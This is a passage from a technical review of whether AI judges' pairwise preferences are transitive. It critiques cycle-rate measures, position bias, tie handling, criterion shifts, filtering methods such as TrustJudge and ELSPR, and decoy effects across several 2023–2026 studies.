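The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign in the exponent, so it gives the probability that B beats A, not that A beats B. If p_AC = 0.9 and p_BC = 0.5, B and C are equally good, so A should also beat B 90% of the time, but the printed formula gives 10%. The mistake is probably only in the text, because the average soft deviation in the win rates across all triples of the 20 models was 0.0004, and reversed predictions would have made it far larger.

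The soft measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the observed and predicted probabilities, averaged over the three pairs. It is zero only when the two probabilities are equal for every pair, which means that the product rule holds. A positive score therefore shows a violation of the product rule, the strictest condition in the hierarchy, but not necessarily of any weaker condition.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Since the first two models are level, under the product rule GPT-4-Turbo should also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus. It won 72%. The paper calls this a subtle violation of transitivity, but the three win rates satisfy WST, moderate transitivity and SST. They are also averages over many instructions, and averaging alone can break the product rule.

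On single instructions, the soft measure also penalises judges for being confident. A judge that ranks three answers A, B, C and picks the higher-ranked one with probability 0.99 in every pair satisfies SST. But because A and B each beat C with probability 0.99, the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split between A and B, while the judge picks A with probability 0.99. With natural logarithms, this judge's soft score would be about 0.13. GPT-4-Turbo's average scores on the four trios were between 0.11 and 0.14, so they could largely reflect probabilities close to 1.

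GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 0.26, although many of its order-averaged preferences were near one half, where the product rule almost holds. Position bias probably raised the score, because the formula measures the deviation before averaging over orders.

### Eight summaries of each article

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for cycles in judgments of summaries. They took 30 articles from SummEval, a standard collection of machine-written summaries, with summaries of each by eight systems. Eight summaries make 28 pairs and 56 triples per article. Four judges compared every pair three times on each of four criteria: coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.

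Between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, depending on the judge, both on coherence alone and across all four criteria. Yet between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. Gupta and Kumar argue that the low average hides widespread inconsistency.

Much of this contrast arises because each article has many triples. If each triple independently had a 1% chance of forming a cycle, the chance of at least one cycle among 56 triples would be 1 − 0.99^56, or 43%. With 20 summaries, each article would have 1,140 triples, and almost every article would have a cycle at the same 1% rate. The share of articles with a cycle therefore depends as much on the number of summaries as on the judge.

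The same calculation with each judge's own cycle rate on coherence gives the fourth column below.

| Judge | Triples in a cycle | Articles with a cycle | Expected if triples were independent | Most cycles in one article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 36% | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 47% | 55% | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 71% | 8 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 90% | 17 |

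All four judges had cycles in fewer articles than would be expected if cycles occurred independently, and the difference was large for Qwen and Mistral. The cycles were concentrated in a few articles, and one article accounted for about a quarter of Mistral's total.

Some concentration of cycles is unavoidable because triples share pairs. If a judge ranks eight summaries perfectly except that it prefers the worst to the best, that one verdict creates six cycles. A single reversed verdict can't explain Mistral's worst article, where 17 of the 56 triples (30%) are cyclic. The largest possible number of cyclic triples among n items is n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLMs Rank?*), which gives 20 for eight items. Coin flips would produce 14 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so Mistral's verdicts on this article were no more transitive than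 random ones.

The lower rates are compatible with a judge that never violates WST. Suppose a judge picks the better summary with probability 0.9 in every pair, and each verdict is the majority of three independent replies. The majority is right 97.2% of the time, so the verdicts form a cycle in 0.972 × 0.028, or 2.7%, of triples, which is in the middle of the reported range. Three repeats are too few to show whether any particular cycle would persist with more repeats.

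The study also does little to control for position bias. The reported 40,320 calls are exactly enough for 30 articles, 28 pairs, four criteria, four judges and three repeats, which leaves none for a separate set with the summaries swapped. A judge that always chose the first summary would produce a perfect ranking with no cycles if the lower-numbered system always came first, but its choices would look random if the order was random.

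Gupta and Kumar's cycle rates suggest that the judge matters more than the criterion. Averaged over the criteria, the four judges' rates range from 1.6% for Llama to 3.5% for Mistral. The rates for the criteria, averaged over the judges, range only from 2.1% to 2.9%. Gupta and Kumar nevertheless conclude that the criterion matters more, based partly on a separate analysis of scores.

The share of triples that are cyclic is easier to compare between studies than the share of articles, because it doesn't automatically grow with the number of items. Pokharel and colleagues had three small open models decide which of two people should get priority for housing or emergency care, and the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the samples of people grew. They contrast this with their Bradley–Terry simulations, where cycles became rarer as they added items. But each new item in the simulations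 extended the range of quality, while a larger random sample of people mostly fills in the same range. Random samples from one pool have the same share of cyclic triples on average, whatever their size, so the result isn't evidence against the Bradley–Terry model.

Even the share of triples that violate transitivity depends on which triples researchers count. *LFQA-HP-1M*, a 2026 dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, gives violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It classes a triple as untestable if B beats both A and C, since no result between A and C could then complete a cycle. Leaving such triples out of the total would raise the rate for coin flips from 25% to at least 33%, and would raise a real judge's rate too.

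### Order swaps in Sage

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Sage, a test of AI judges that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, six models of very different strength, from Gemini-2.5-Pro down to Llama-3.2-1B, wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six, so the answers are much closer in quality. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts, and may declare a tie in any comparison.

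Sage reports two measures:

- The order-swap rate, which the paper calls intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs for which the two orders give different results. A judge that prefers A when A comes first must also prefer A when A comes second, and a tie must remain a tie.
- The order-violation score, or weak total order violation, is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

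The order-violation score doesn't measure transitivity alone, because it also counts disagreements between the two reading orders. In any ranking, A's position relative to B is the same whichever answer the judge reads first. If the two verdicts on a pair disagree, at least one has to change to fit a ranking, and that change doesn't fix any other pair. The order-violation score is therefore at least 15 times the order-swap rate, both for each question and on average over all questions.

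| Judge | Set | Order-swap rate | 15 × order-swap rate | Order-violation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Easy | 0.072 | 1.08 | 1.091 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Hard | 0.250 | 3.75 | 4.079 |
| GPT-5-Chat | Easy | 0.143 | 2.15 | 2.158 |
| GPT-5-Chat | Hard | 0.436 | 6.54 | 6.700 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Easy | 0.160 | 2.40 | 2.485 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Hard | 0.460 | 6.90 | 7.756 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | 0.221 | 3.32 | 3.410 |
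| Llama-3.1-8B | Hard | 0.573 | 8.60 | 8.869 |

For Gemini-2.5-Pro on the easy set, order swaps account for 1.08 of the 1.091 changes per question. Each question that needs further changes adds at least one to the total, so at most about one question in 50 needed any, even allowing for rounding. Across all 13 judges, the changes required by order swaps make up at least 94% of the score on the easy set and 89% on the hard set. The close match between the two measures in Sage's results therefore largely follows from how they are defined.

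Subtracting the minimum doesn't give a clean measure of cycles either. When the two verdicts on a pair disagree, the calculation can keep whichever one fits the ranking better, so a judge with many order swaps has fewer firm preferences left to contradict each other. A judge that always picks the first answer has an order-swap rate of 1 and an order-violation score of exactly 15, which leaves no excess. This may partly explain why GPT-5-Chat has a smaller excess on the hard set than Gemini-2.5-Pro (0.16 against 0.33) despite changing its verdict far more often.

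The order-swap rate also mixes position bias with random variation, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, because the judge answers only once in each order. Suppose a judge has no position bias and picks the better answer with probability 0.85. Two independent verdicts will disagree 25.5% of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15), which is about the rate for Gemini-2.5-Pro on the hard set. This hypothetical judge satisfies both WST and SST.

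Sage does show that single verdicts become much less dependable when the answers are similar. The average order-swap rate of the 13 judges rose from 15% on the easy set to 41% on the hard set. According to the paper's summary, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 are both inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. The paper's results support this for Gemini, but the figure for GPT-5-Chat is 44%.

### Models from 2026

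All of these judges are now old. Several studies from 2026 cover newer models, but most measure order swaps or preferences about something other than the quality of answers.

When the order of the answers is swapped, the newest models do better in some tests but are far from perfect. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 16 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and on the harder JudgeBench. The median judge changed its verdict in 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. GLM-5's rate rose from 9.6% on MT-Bench to 22.7% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench, at 0.58 times their MT-Bench rates. This doesn't contradict Sage, because its hard set has similar answers, not necessarily harder questions.

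In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared pairs of research ideas in both orders. On novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict in both orders at least 89.0% of the time, and Opus 4.8 at least 80.3%. On significance and clarity, Opus 4.8 changed its verdict in 24% to 28% of comparisons, so a more recent model can still be sensitive to order when the criterion is vague. Preferences averaged over both orders may still form a ranking without cycles, so these figures don't measure how often preferences form cycles.

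The clearest evidence on cycles comes from *Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026), in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 judged which of two software licences was more permissive. The study found few cycles. Of the 3,757 verdicts on which all three models agreed, only eight (0.2%) contradicted the single order that fitted the most comparisons. This is a favourable case, because a licence's terms largely settle how permissive it is, and keeping only unanimous verdicts removes many of the hard comparisons.

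Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, let 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose which of two questions to answer. More capable models formed fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the cycle rate. Without the six models that had the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. The cycle rate came from raw choices at temperature 1, so it includes cycles that arose by chance. More capable models also had stronger preferences, which would make chance cycles rarer even if every model satisfied WST.

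The moral comparisons by Wasson and colleagues avoid this problem because they use probabilities read directly from the models. But each set of seven scenes contained 35 triples, and a single violation made the whole set fail, so the failure of 24 sets out of 60 is consistent with a much lower rate per triple. In one order of the most severe scenes, for example, Llama 4 Maverick failed because of a single triple (emotional harm, fairness and authority). The same three principles also formed a cycle in the other order, so order alone probably doesn't explain this violation.

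None of these five studies measures how often a 2026 model forms cycles when it grades open-ended answers. The results suggest that such cycles are uncommon when the answers differ clearly and the criterion is precise. They provide little evidence about close answers, where the older judges had most of their problems.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

The figures below have different units and different sources of error, so a lower number doesn't mean a more transitive judge.

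| Study and judge | What the figure measures | Result | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Instructions on which three preferences fit no ranking, with a tie band | 4.0–8.5% | Near-ties count as ties, which creates extra violations |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | The same, without the tie band | 0.2–2.9% | Tiny preferences count fully, and there are only four trios |
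| Gupta and Kumar, four judges | Triples of summaries that form a cycle | 0.8–4.1% | Chance cycles, and position bias in either direction |
| Gupta and Kumar, four judges | Articles with at least one cycle among 56 triples | 33–67% | Rises with the number of summaries per article |
| *LFQA-HP-1M*, three judges | Testable triples of long answers that form a cycle | 4.7–15.3% | Leaves some transitive triples out of the total |
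| Feng and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Pro | Pairs whose verdict depends on the order | 7.2% easy, 25.0% hard | Random variation, and it involves no triples |
| Feng and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Pro | Verdicts out of 30 that must change to fit a ranking | 1.09 easy, 4.08 hard | Almost entirely order swaps |
| *Structuring license permissiveness*, three 2026 models | Unanimous verdicts that contradict the best single order | 0.2% | Excludes every comparison on which the models disagreed |

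## Why do judges form cycles, and what reduces them?

Any judge that is less than certain produces some cycles by chance, and repeating each comparison makes these less common. Other causes of violations include position bias, ties, criteria that change from pair to pair, and averaging over prompts. Reducing one can make another worse. For example, judging each pair in both orders removes much of the effect of position bias but creates ties.

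### Position bias

A judge that always picks the first answer it reads will form a cycle if the evaluator shows it A before B, B before C and C before A. If the order is random for each pair, two of the eight possible arrangements produce a cycle, so this judge forms cycles 25% of the time, as often as one that picks answers at random.

Most judges also respond to quality. In a simple model, the log-odds of an answer winning equal its lead in quality, plus a bonus if it comes first or minus that bonus if it comes second. Suppose A is one unit better than B, B is one unit better than C, and the bonus is 4. Then A beats B with probability 0.993 when A comes first and 0.047 when A comes second, an average of 0.520. The average is also 0.520 for B over C, and it is 0.558 for A over C. In this model the average favours the better answer however large the bonus is, so averaging over both orders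 recovers the ranking A, B, C.

The averages are close to one half, though, so a study with a tie band could still count them as a violation.

Xu and colleagues measured how much GPT-4-Turbo's preferences changed when the two answers swapped places, and summed the changes over the three pairs in each trio. The larger the total, the more often the preferences violated transitivity. In the most closely matched trio, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the same answer in both orders for all three pairs on 217 of the 805 instructions, and only one of these instructions had a violation. There were 67 violations among the other 588. Position bias probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because close answers make both order effects and near-ties more likely.

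Judging each pair in both orders, rather than in one random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%, depending on the trio, with the smallest reduction in the most closely matched trio. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations. In a single order, GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were mostly close to 0 or 1, depending on which answer came first, and averaging the two orders moved most of them inside the tie band.

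Without the band, GPT-3.5-Turbo rarely violated transitivity. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, determined its averaged preferences. Such biases don't cause cycles, since a judge that always chose the longer answer, for example, would be transitive.

### Ties

Indifference need not be transitive, even in a judge with a consistent scale. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a row of colours running from yellow to orange, in which neighbours look alike but the ends clearly differ. Suppose a judge notices only quality differences of more than one point, and the answers A, B and C are worth 1.2, 0.6 and 0 points. The judge calls A and B equal and B and C equal, but prefers A to C.

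Yu and colleagues say that unnoticed differences can also lead to strict cycles, but a fixed threshold alone cannot cause them. If A leads B by more than a point and B leads C by more than a point, A leads C by more than two. A cycle needs another condition, such as a rule that forbids ties. If the judge in the example had to guess between A and B and between B and C, it would form a cycle 25% of the time.

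*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) provides good evidence for the threshold explanation. Six small models, including GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality, giving 12 combinations of judge and data set. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and a disagreement between the orders counted as a tie.

- Strict cycles made up 0.0% of triples in all 12.
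- Triples in which A beat B and B beat C, but A tied with C, made up at most 0.9% in 11 of the 12. The exception was GPT-5.4-nano on the essays, at 4.9%.
- Triples with two ties and one win made up between 3.6% and 29.3%. This is the only kind of violation that a fixed threshold can produce.

Gemma-3-4B had the highest violation rates, and it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of the pairs of school texts and 34% of the pairs of essays. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between violations and order inconsistency was 0.93.

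Counting disagreements between the two presentation orders as ties can make a judge look intransitive even if it satisfies SST. Suppose such a judge has no position bias and picks the better answer with probability 0.8 in every pair. If it judges each pair once, 16% of triples form a cycle. If it judges each pair in both orders and disagreements count as ties, strict cycles fall to 1.7%, but 39% of triples fit no ranking because of the ties.

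Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found that most violations in their data involved ties, and they proposed a different way to combine the two orders. The judge can answer "A", "B" or "tie", and the method uses the probability of each outcome instead of only the verdict. If p₁ gives the probabilities with A shown first and p₂ gives them with B shown first, the totals are

m(A) = p₁(A) + p₂(A),
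m(B) = p₁(B) + p₂(B),
m(tie) = p₁(tie) + p₂(tie),

and the outcome with the largest total becomes the verdict.

For example, suppose the probabilities of A, B and a tie are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 when A comes first, and 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15 when B comes first. A wins in one order and B in the other, so the usual rule records a tie. TrustJudge adds the probabilities from both orders, which gives 1.05 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.25 for a tie, so it chooses A.

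The method greatly reduced violations for all four judges in the main test. The table gives the share of five-answer sets with at least one violation.

| Judge | Disagreements count as ties | Probabilities summed over both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.69% | 17.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.03% | 8.46% |
| GPT-4o | 24.33% | 6.01% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.22% | 4.40% |

A set of five answers contains ten triples, so the rates per triple are lower. For sets of four, Llama-3.1-70B's rate fell from 7.23% to 1.94%.

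Much of the improvement probably comes from recording fewer ties, since ties caused most of the violations. The method still has value. For the judge that picks the better answer with probability 0.8, the totals are always 1.6 and 0.4, so the method would recover the correct ranking every time. The judges in this test, however, wrote a short explanation before each verdict, and the probabilities may vary with the explanation. Agreement with the reference verdicts also rose by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points, but a tie counted as wrong whenever the reference verdict had a winner, which favours any method that produces fewer ties.

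Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler method for cases where the probabilities of the three outcomes aren't available. It keeps the verdict from whichever order has lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. On sets of four, summing the probabilities worked better for three of the four judges tested, including GPT-4o (2.83% against 4.48%). The perplexity method worked better for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

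### Shifting criteria

A judge can also form strict cycles when different criteria decide different pairs. Yu and colleagues give an example with three answers and three criteria.

| | Rigour | Richness | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | best | worst | middle |
| Answer B | middle | best | worst |
| Answer C | worst | middle | best |

Suppose the judge prefers whichever answer is better on most criteria. It picks A over B for rigour and vividness, B over C for rigour and richness, and C over A for richness and vividness. Each criterion ranks the three answers consistently, but choosing by majority creates a cycle. If the judge instead scored each answer on each criterion and added the scores with fixed weights, no cycle could occur.

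The pattern also occurs in real test results. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, using measures such as accuracy, running time and output length. Preferring whichever model did better on at least two of three measures produced cycles in many subjects. The search covered 20 combinations of measures and counted a subject if any combination gave a cycle, so the result doesn't show how common such cycles are. The study also didn't use an AI judge.

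Feng and colleagues argue that AI judges shift their criteria, and call this "situational preference". To test the idea, they had a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. On the hard set of their Sage test, the order-swap rate fell by 16.1% and the order-violation score by 11.0%.

This shows a fixed rubric can make verdicts more stable, but it is weak evidence about cycles. An order swap involves the same two answers both times, so it can't show that the judge uses different criteria for different answers. Order swaps account for at least 89% of the order-violation score on the hard set. If both reductions are for the same judge, the fall in order swaps alone should have lowered the score by at least 14%. The score fell by less, which suggests that the other contradictions increased.

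Another remedy is to judge one criterion at a time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, found that splitting an overall judgment into separate checklist items reduced cycles but did not remove them. Separate criteria can still produce many ties. When Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B judge factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately, an average of 44.65% of four-answer sets had a violation under the usual tie rule, far above the 7.23% for overall quality on different questions and answers. Summing the probabilities reduced the 44.65% to 16.21%.

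A judge's criteria may also change between repeats of the same comparison. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes that a model has several rankings and uses one of them each time it answers. The researchers repeatedly asked seven open models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks, such as deciding which of two jokes was funnier or which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. In nearly every case, the SST violations were too large to be explained by one score per item plus independent noise. This was still true when the researchers looked at each wording and order separately.

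A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new choices better than one with a single ranking. The estimated number of rankings varied widely. It was one for Gemma 3 12B on the jokes and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B on moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. But SST violations alone do not show that a language model has more than one ranking, because SST can fail with a single ranking if some pairs are easier to compare than others, as in the bicycle and pony example.

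### Averaging over prompts

Prompts can play the same role as the criteria in the table above. Win rates across prompts can form a cycle even when the judge is transitive on every prompt, as in the Condorcet paradox, so no improvement to the judge would remove such a cycle. The evaluator can only look at prompts separately, or group them by task and report a win rate for each group.

The size of the win rates can show whether averaging is a sufficient explanation. On a prompt where the judge's verdicts form a ranking, at most two of the three verdicts "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" can hold. If this is true of every prompt, the average win rates must satisfy

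p_AB + p_BC + p_CA ≤ 2,

so at least one of them is no higher than 2/3. Suppose the three win rates are all 70%. Their sum is 2.1, and since a prompt with a cycle adds at most one extra win, at least 10% of the prompts must have cyclic verdicts. A cycle of 55% win rates has a sum of only 1.65, so it could come entirely from averaging.

### Reasoning, checklists and the option to tie

Xu and colleagues tried six prompts with GPT-4-Turbo on the most closely matched trio. For the checklist prompts, the model first wrote a list of yes-or-no questions about each instruction. Each figure in the table is a number of instructions out of 805.

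| Prompt | No preference reversed by order | Violations, with tie band | Violations, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Direct verdict, checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

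Step-by-step reasoning made the judge less sensitive to order but more than doubled its violations. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's conflicting criteria. A simpler explanation is that reasoning pushes each verdict's probability close to 0 or 1. If the verdicts from the two orders then disagree, their average is very close to one half, so the comparison counts as a tie or a tiny difference decides the winner. This would explain why 152 of the 153 violations occurred on instructions where order reversed at least one preference.

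The checklist had little effect on direct verdicts and made step-by-step verdicts slightly worse. The option to tie appeared only in prompts that also asked for reasoning, so we compare it with the step-by-step prompt. Allowing ties reduced violations slightly with the tie band, from 153 to 144, but nearly doubled them without it. Yu and colleagues also found that allowing ties increased violations. On their measure, which counts answers instead of triples, the average for Qwen2.5-Max over five sets of questions rose from 68.0% to 76.6%.

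Feng and colleagues found more benefit from reasoning, but they mainly measured consistency under order swaps. The open model gpt-oss-120b became somewhat more consistent at higher reasoning settings. Most judges became less consistent on the easy set when they had to give a verdict without an explanation. Results on the hard set were mixed, and a few of the strongest judges stayed stable or improved slightly.

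Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily make it a more consistent judge. Wang and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Under the usual tie rule, 44.61% of its four-answer sets had a violation, compared with 20.26% for the ordinary version. They suspect that training focused on mathematics damaged its ability to judge.

### Panels, debates and fine-tuned judges

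Feng and colleagues also tested panels of judges. On the hard set, a panel of three strong models had an order-swap rate of 24.5%, against 25.0% for its best member, Gemini-2.5-Pro. A panel of three weaker models had a rate of 40.0%, against 41.5% for its best member. The gains were larger on the easy set, where the panels' rates were 7% and 13% lower than their best members' in relative terms. These gains are modest for three times as many calls, and asking the best member three times might have helped as much. A panel can also create cycles when every member is transitive, as averaging over prompts can.

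Verdicts usually became less consistent when copies of one model took roles such as critic and scientist and debated the answers before giving a verdict. The order-swap rate of Qwen3-4B rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easy set and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the hard set. Changing the number of rounds, one of the roles or the way the copies exchanged arguments didn't solve the problem.

Debate also made Qwen3-30B worse than the ordinary judge on the hard set, where its order-swap rate was 51.8% with debate and 41.3% in the main Sage results. This was the only case where debate appeared to help, because the debate test used a baseline of 64.9%. The baseline judge seems not to have given explanations. Its order-violation score was 52% higher than in the main results, the same increase that Feng and colleagues report for this model when it gave no explanation.

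Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of judgments, had a larger effect. On the hard set, five of six fine-tuned judges had order-swap rates 21% to 35% lower than their base models, while JudgeLRM-3B's rate was 10% higher. Fine-tuning did not bring these small models close to Gemini-2.5-Pro. The best of the six, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, still changed its verdict on 44.0% of pairs.

### Removing cycles from training data

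Developers often train small judges on the verdicts of larger ones, and this can pass on the larger judges' contradictions. Yu and colleagues designed ELSPR to remove these contradictions before training. It represents each answer to a question as a point and draws an arrow from the loser to the winner of each comparison. If the verdict changes when the two answers are presented in the opposite order, it draws arrows both ways.

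The method then finds strongly connected components, which are groups of answers where every answer can be reached from every other by following the arrows. In a ranking without ties, each answer is its own component. When a component contains several answers, ELSPR orders them by their number of wins and treats equal numbers as ties. It keeps the original verdicts that agree with the new order and discards the others.

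For example, suppose a judge ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, except that it prefers D to A. All four belong to one component. A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each, so the new order puts A and B level, ahead of C and D. ELSPR keeps A over C, B over C and B over D. It discards D over A, along with A over B and C over D, which the new order treats as ties. Discarding only D over A would have broken every cycle, so the method can discard many sound verdicts.

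Yu and colleagues collected Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts on answers by 14 models to questions from AlpacaEval, then filtered the verdicts, keeping about 80%. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the full and filtered data and tested them on answers by seven other models. They measured the share of answers that belong to a component of three or more answers, excluding components in which every pair is tied. This share averaged 64.28% after training on the full data, 50.50% after training on the filtered data, and 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max itself. Removing a random 20% of the verdicts gave results similar to the full data, so the improvement did not come simply from using less data. Filtering also helped when they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B.

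These percentages are high partly because one verdict can connect many answers. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that it prefers the worst to the best, all seven belong to one component, although only five of the 35 triples (14%) form a cycle. If instead the two orders give different verdicts only on the best and worst answers, all seven still belong to one component, even though there is no strict cycle.

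The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer strict cycles. When the judge's verdict on a pair changes with the order of the answers, ELSPR discards at least one of the two verdicts, so the filtered data never contain opposite preferences for the same pair. The trained judge may simply have learned to be less sensitive to order. Its agreement with human preferences rose only from 66.5% to 67.1% on about 650 questions.

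## Does a third answer change the judge's choice between two?

Comparisons of two answers cannot show whether a third answer would change the choice between them. Testing this requires a choice among three or more answers, and few researchers have tried it with AI judges. In the largest experiment, adding a near-copy of an answer reduced that answer's votes more than adding an unrelated answer of similar quality did. The effect was small and may come partly from averaging over prompts. No published test seems to have added a decoy to real answers and had an AI judge pick the best, so the evidence about decoys comes from choices between products and job candidates.

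### Attraction, compromise and similarity

Research on human choice describes three common ways for a new option to change the balance between two others.

- In the attraction effect, adding a decoy makes the option that beats it more popular.
- In the compromise effect, an option gains because the new one turns it into the middle choice.
- In the similarity effect, the new option takes votes mainly from the option it resembles.

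Suppose a judge choosing between a long answer, A, and a short one, B, picks each half the time. The table shows how adding a third answer, C, could produce each effect.

| Effect | Answer C | A | B | C | Odds of A over B | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | A with a mistake added | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1.4 | IIA and regularity |
| Compromise | Much longer than A | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 1.8 | IIA and regularity |
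| Similarity | A in slightly different words | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.52 | IIA only |

The odds of A over B were 1 before C was added, and all three effects change them, so all three violate IIA. The similarity effect does not violate regularity, because neither A nor B gains votes. The other two examples do, because A's share rises above 0.50.

Milder attraction and compromise effects violate only IIA. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes the compromise effect as a middle option tending to become the most popular choice once it has a more extreme option on each side. If the judge picked A, B and C with probabilities 0.42, 0.28 and 0.30, A would be the most popular answer and the odds of A over B would be 1.5, but the judge would still pick A less often than when it chose between only A and B.

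A decoy can break a tie between two answers if the judge counts how many rivals each answer beats on each criterion and adds up the counts. Suppose A is clearer than B, and B is more accurate than A, so both score 1. Now add a decoy that is a little less clear and less accurate than A, but still clearer than B. A beats two rivals on clarity and one on accuracy, so it scores 3. B beats two on accuracy and none on clarity, so it scores 2.

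The same rule cannot produce a compromise effect. An answer in the middle on both criteria beats one rival on each, so it scores 2. Each extreme answer beats two rivals on one criterion and none on the other, so it also scores 2. If the judge gives one criterion more weight, the best answer on that criterion wins. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* draws the same contrast for a rule that adds up ranks across attributes.

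### Decoys among products and job candidates

The first decoy tests on language models used options with two simple attributes. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) had models choose between products such as phones and cars, each with a price and a quality rating. They measured how much more often a model chose the target, the product that beats the decoy, when the decoy was added to the options.

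The results were mixed. Mistral-Instruct chose the target 24 percentage points more often when it was the more expensive product, but 3 points less often when it was the cheaper one. Flan-T5 chose expensive targets 18 points less often and cheap ones 20 points more often. The original GPT-3 chose the target less often in both cases, by 15 and 17 points. Itzhak and colleagues treat these drops as a bias opposite to the human one. But a model that chose at random would also drop 17 points, because its chance of picking the target would fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

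*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) found a clearer effect when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted as recruiters for six jobs. For a nursing job, the target candidate had 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, the competitor had 6 and 3, and the decoy had 2 and 5. The target therefore had more experience than the decoy in both skills, while the competitor had more only in clinical decision-making. The prompt called the two skills equally important, and the researchers averaged the results over all orders of the candidates.

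Adding the decoy raised the target's probability in all six jobs for GPT-3.5 and in five of six for GPT-4. This increase violated regularity as well as IIA. Candidates who were worse than both the target and the competitor had little influence, which suggests that the decoy's position relative to the other two mattered, not just the presence of a weak third candidate. The effect persisted when the prompt warned about decoys. GPT-4 also showed signs of the compromise effect.

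These models are old, and the tasks were very artificial. A judge grading real answers has to estimate how accurate or clear each one is, and it may not detect that one answer is worse than another in every respect.

### Near-copies among real answers

Bakshi and colleagues tested the similarity effect with real answers. They could not test it in their analysis of human votes because Chatbot Arena shows only two answers at a time.

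Eight inexpensive models answered 200 English prompts from Chatbot Arena. They included four pairs of related models. Two pairs were successive versions (Llama 3.1 and 3.3 70B, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2), and two were different sizes from one generation (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen3 14B and 32B). The four judges were GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each judge saw two or three anonymous answers at a time and named the best with a single letter. Together they made 138,400 judgments.

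Each test menu contained answers from two sibling models, S₁ and S₂, and an unrelated model, T. A second menu kept S₁ and T but replaced S₂ with a placebo, an answer U from a third lab. Pairing each of the four sets of siblings with four different outsiders gave 16 designs. The judges saw every menu in three orders, so each answer appeared once in each position.

The measure is the change in the log-odds of T over S₁ when the sibling takes the placebo's place:

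δ = log [P(T) / P(S₁)] on the menu {S₁, S₂, T} − log [P(T) / P(S₁)] on the menu {S₁, U, T}.

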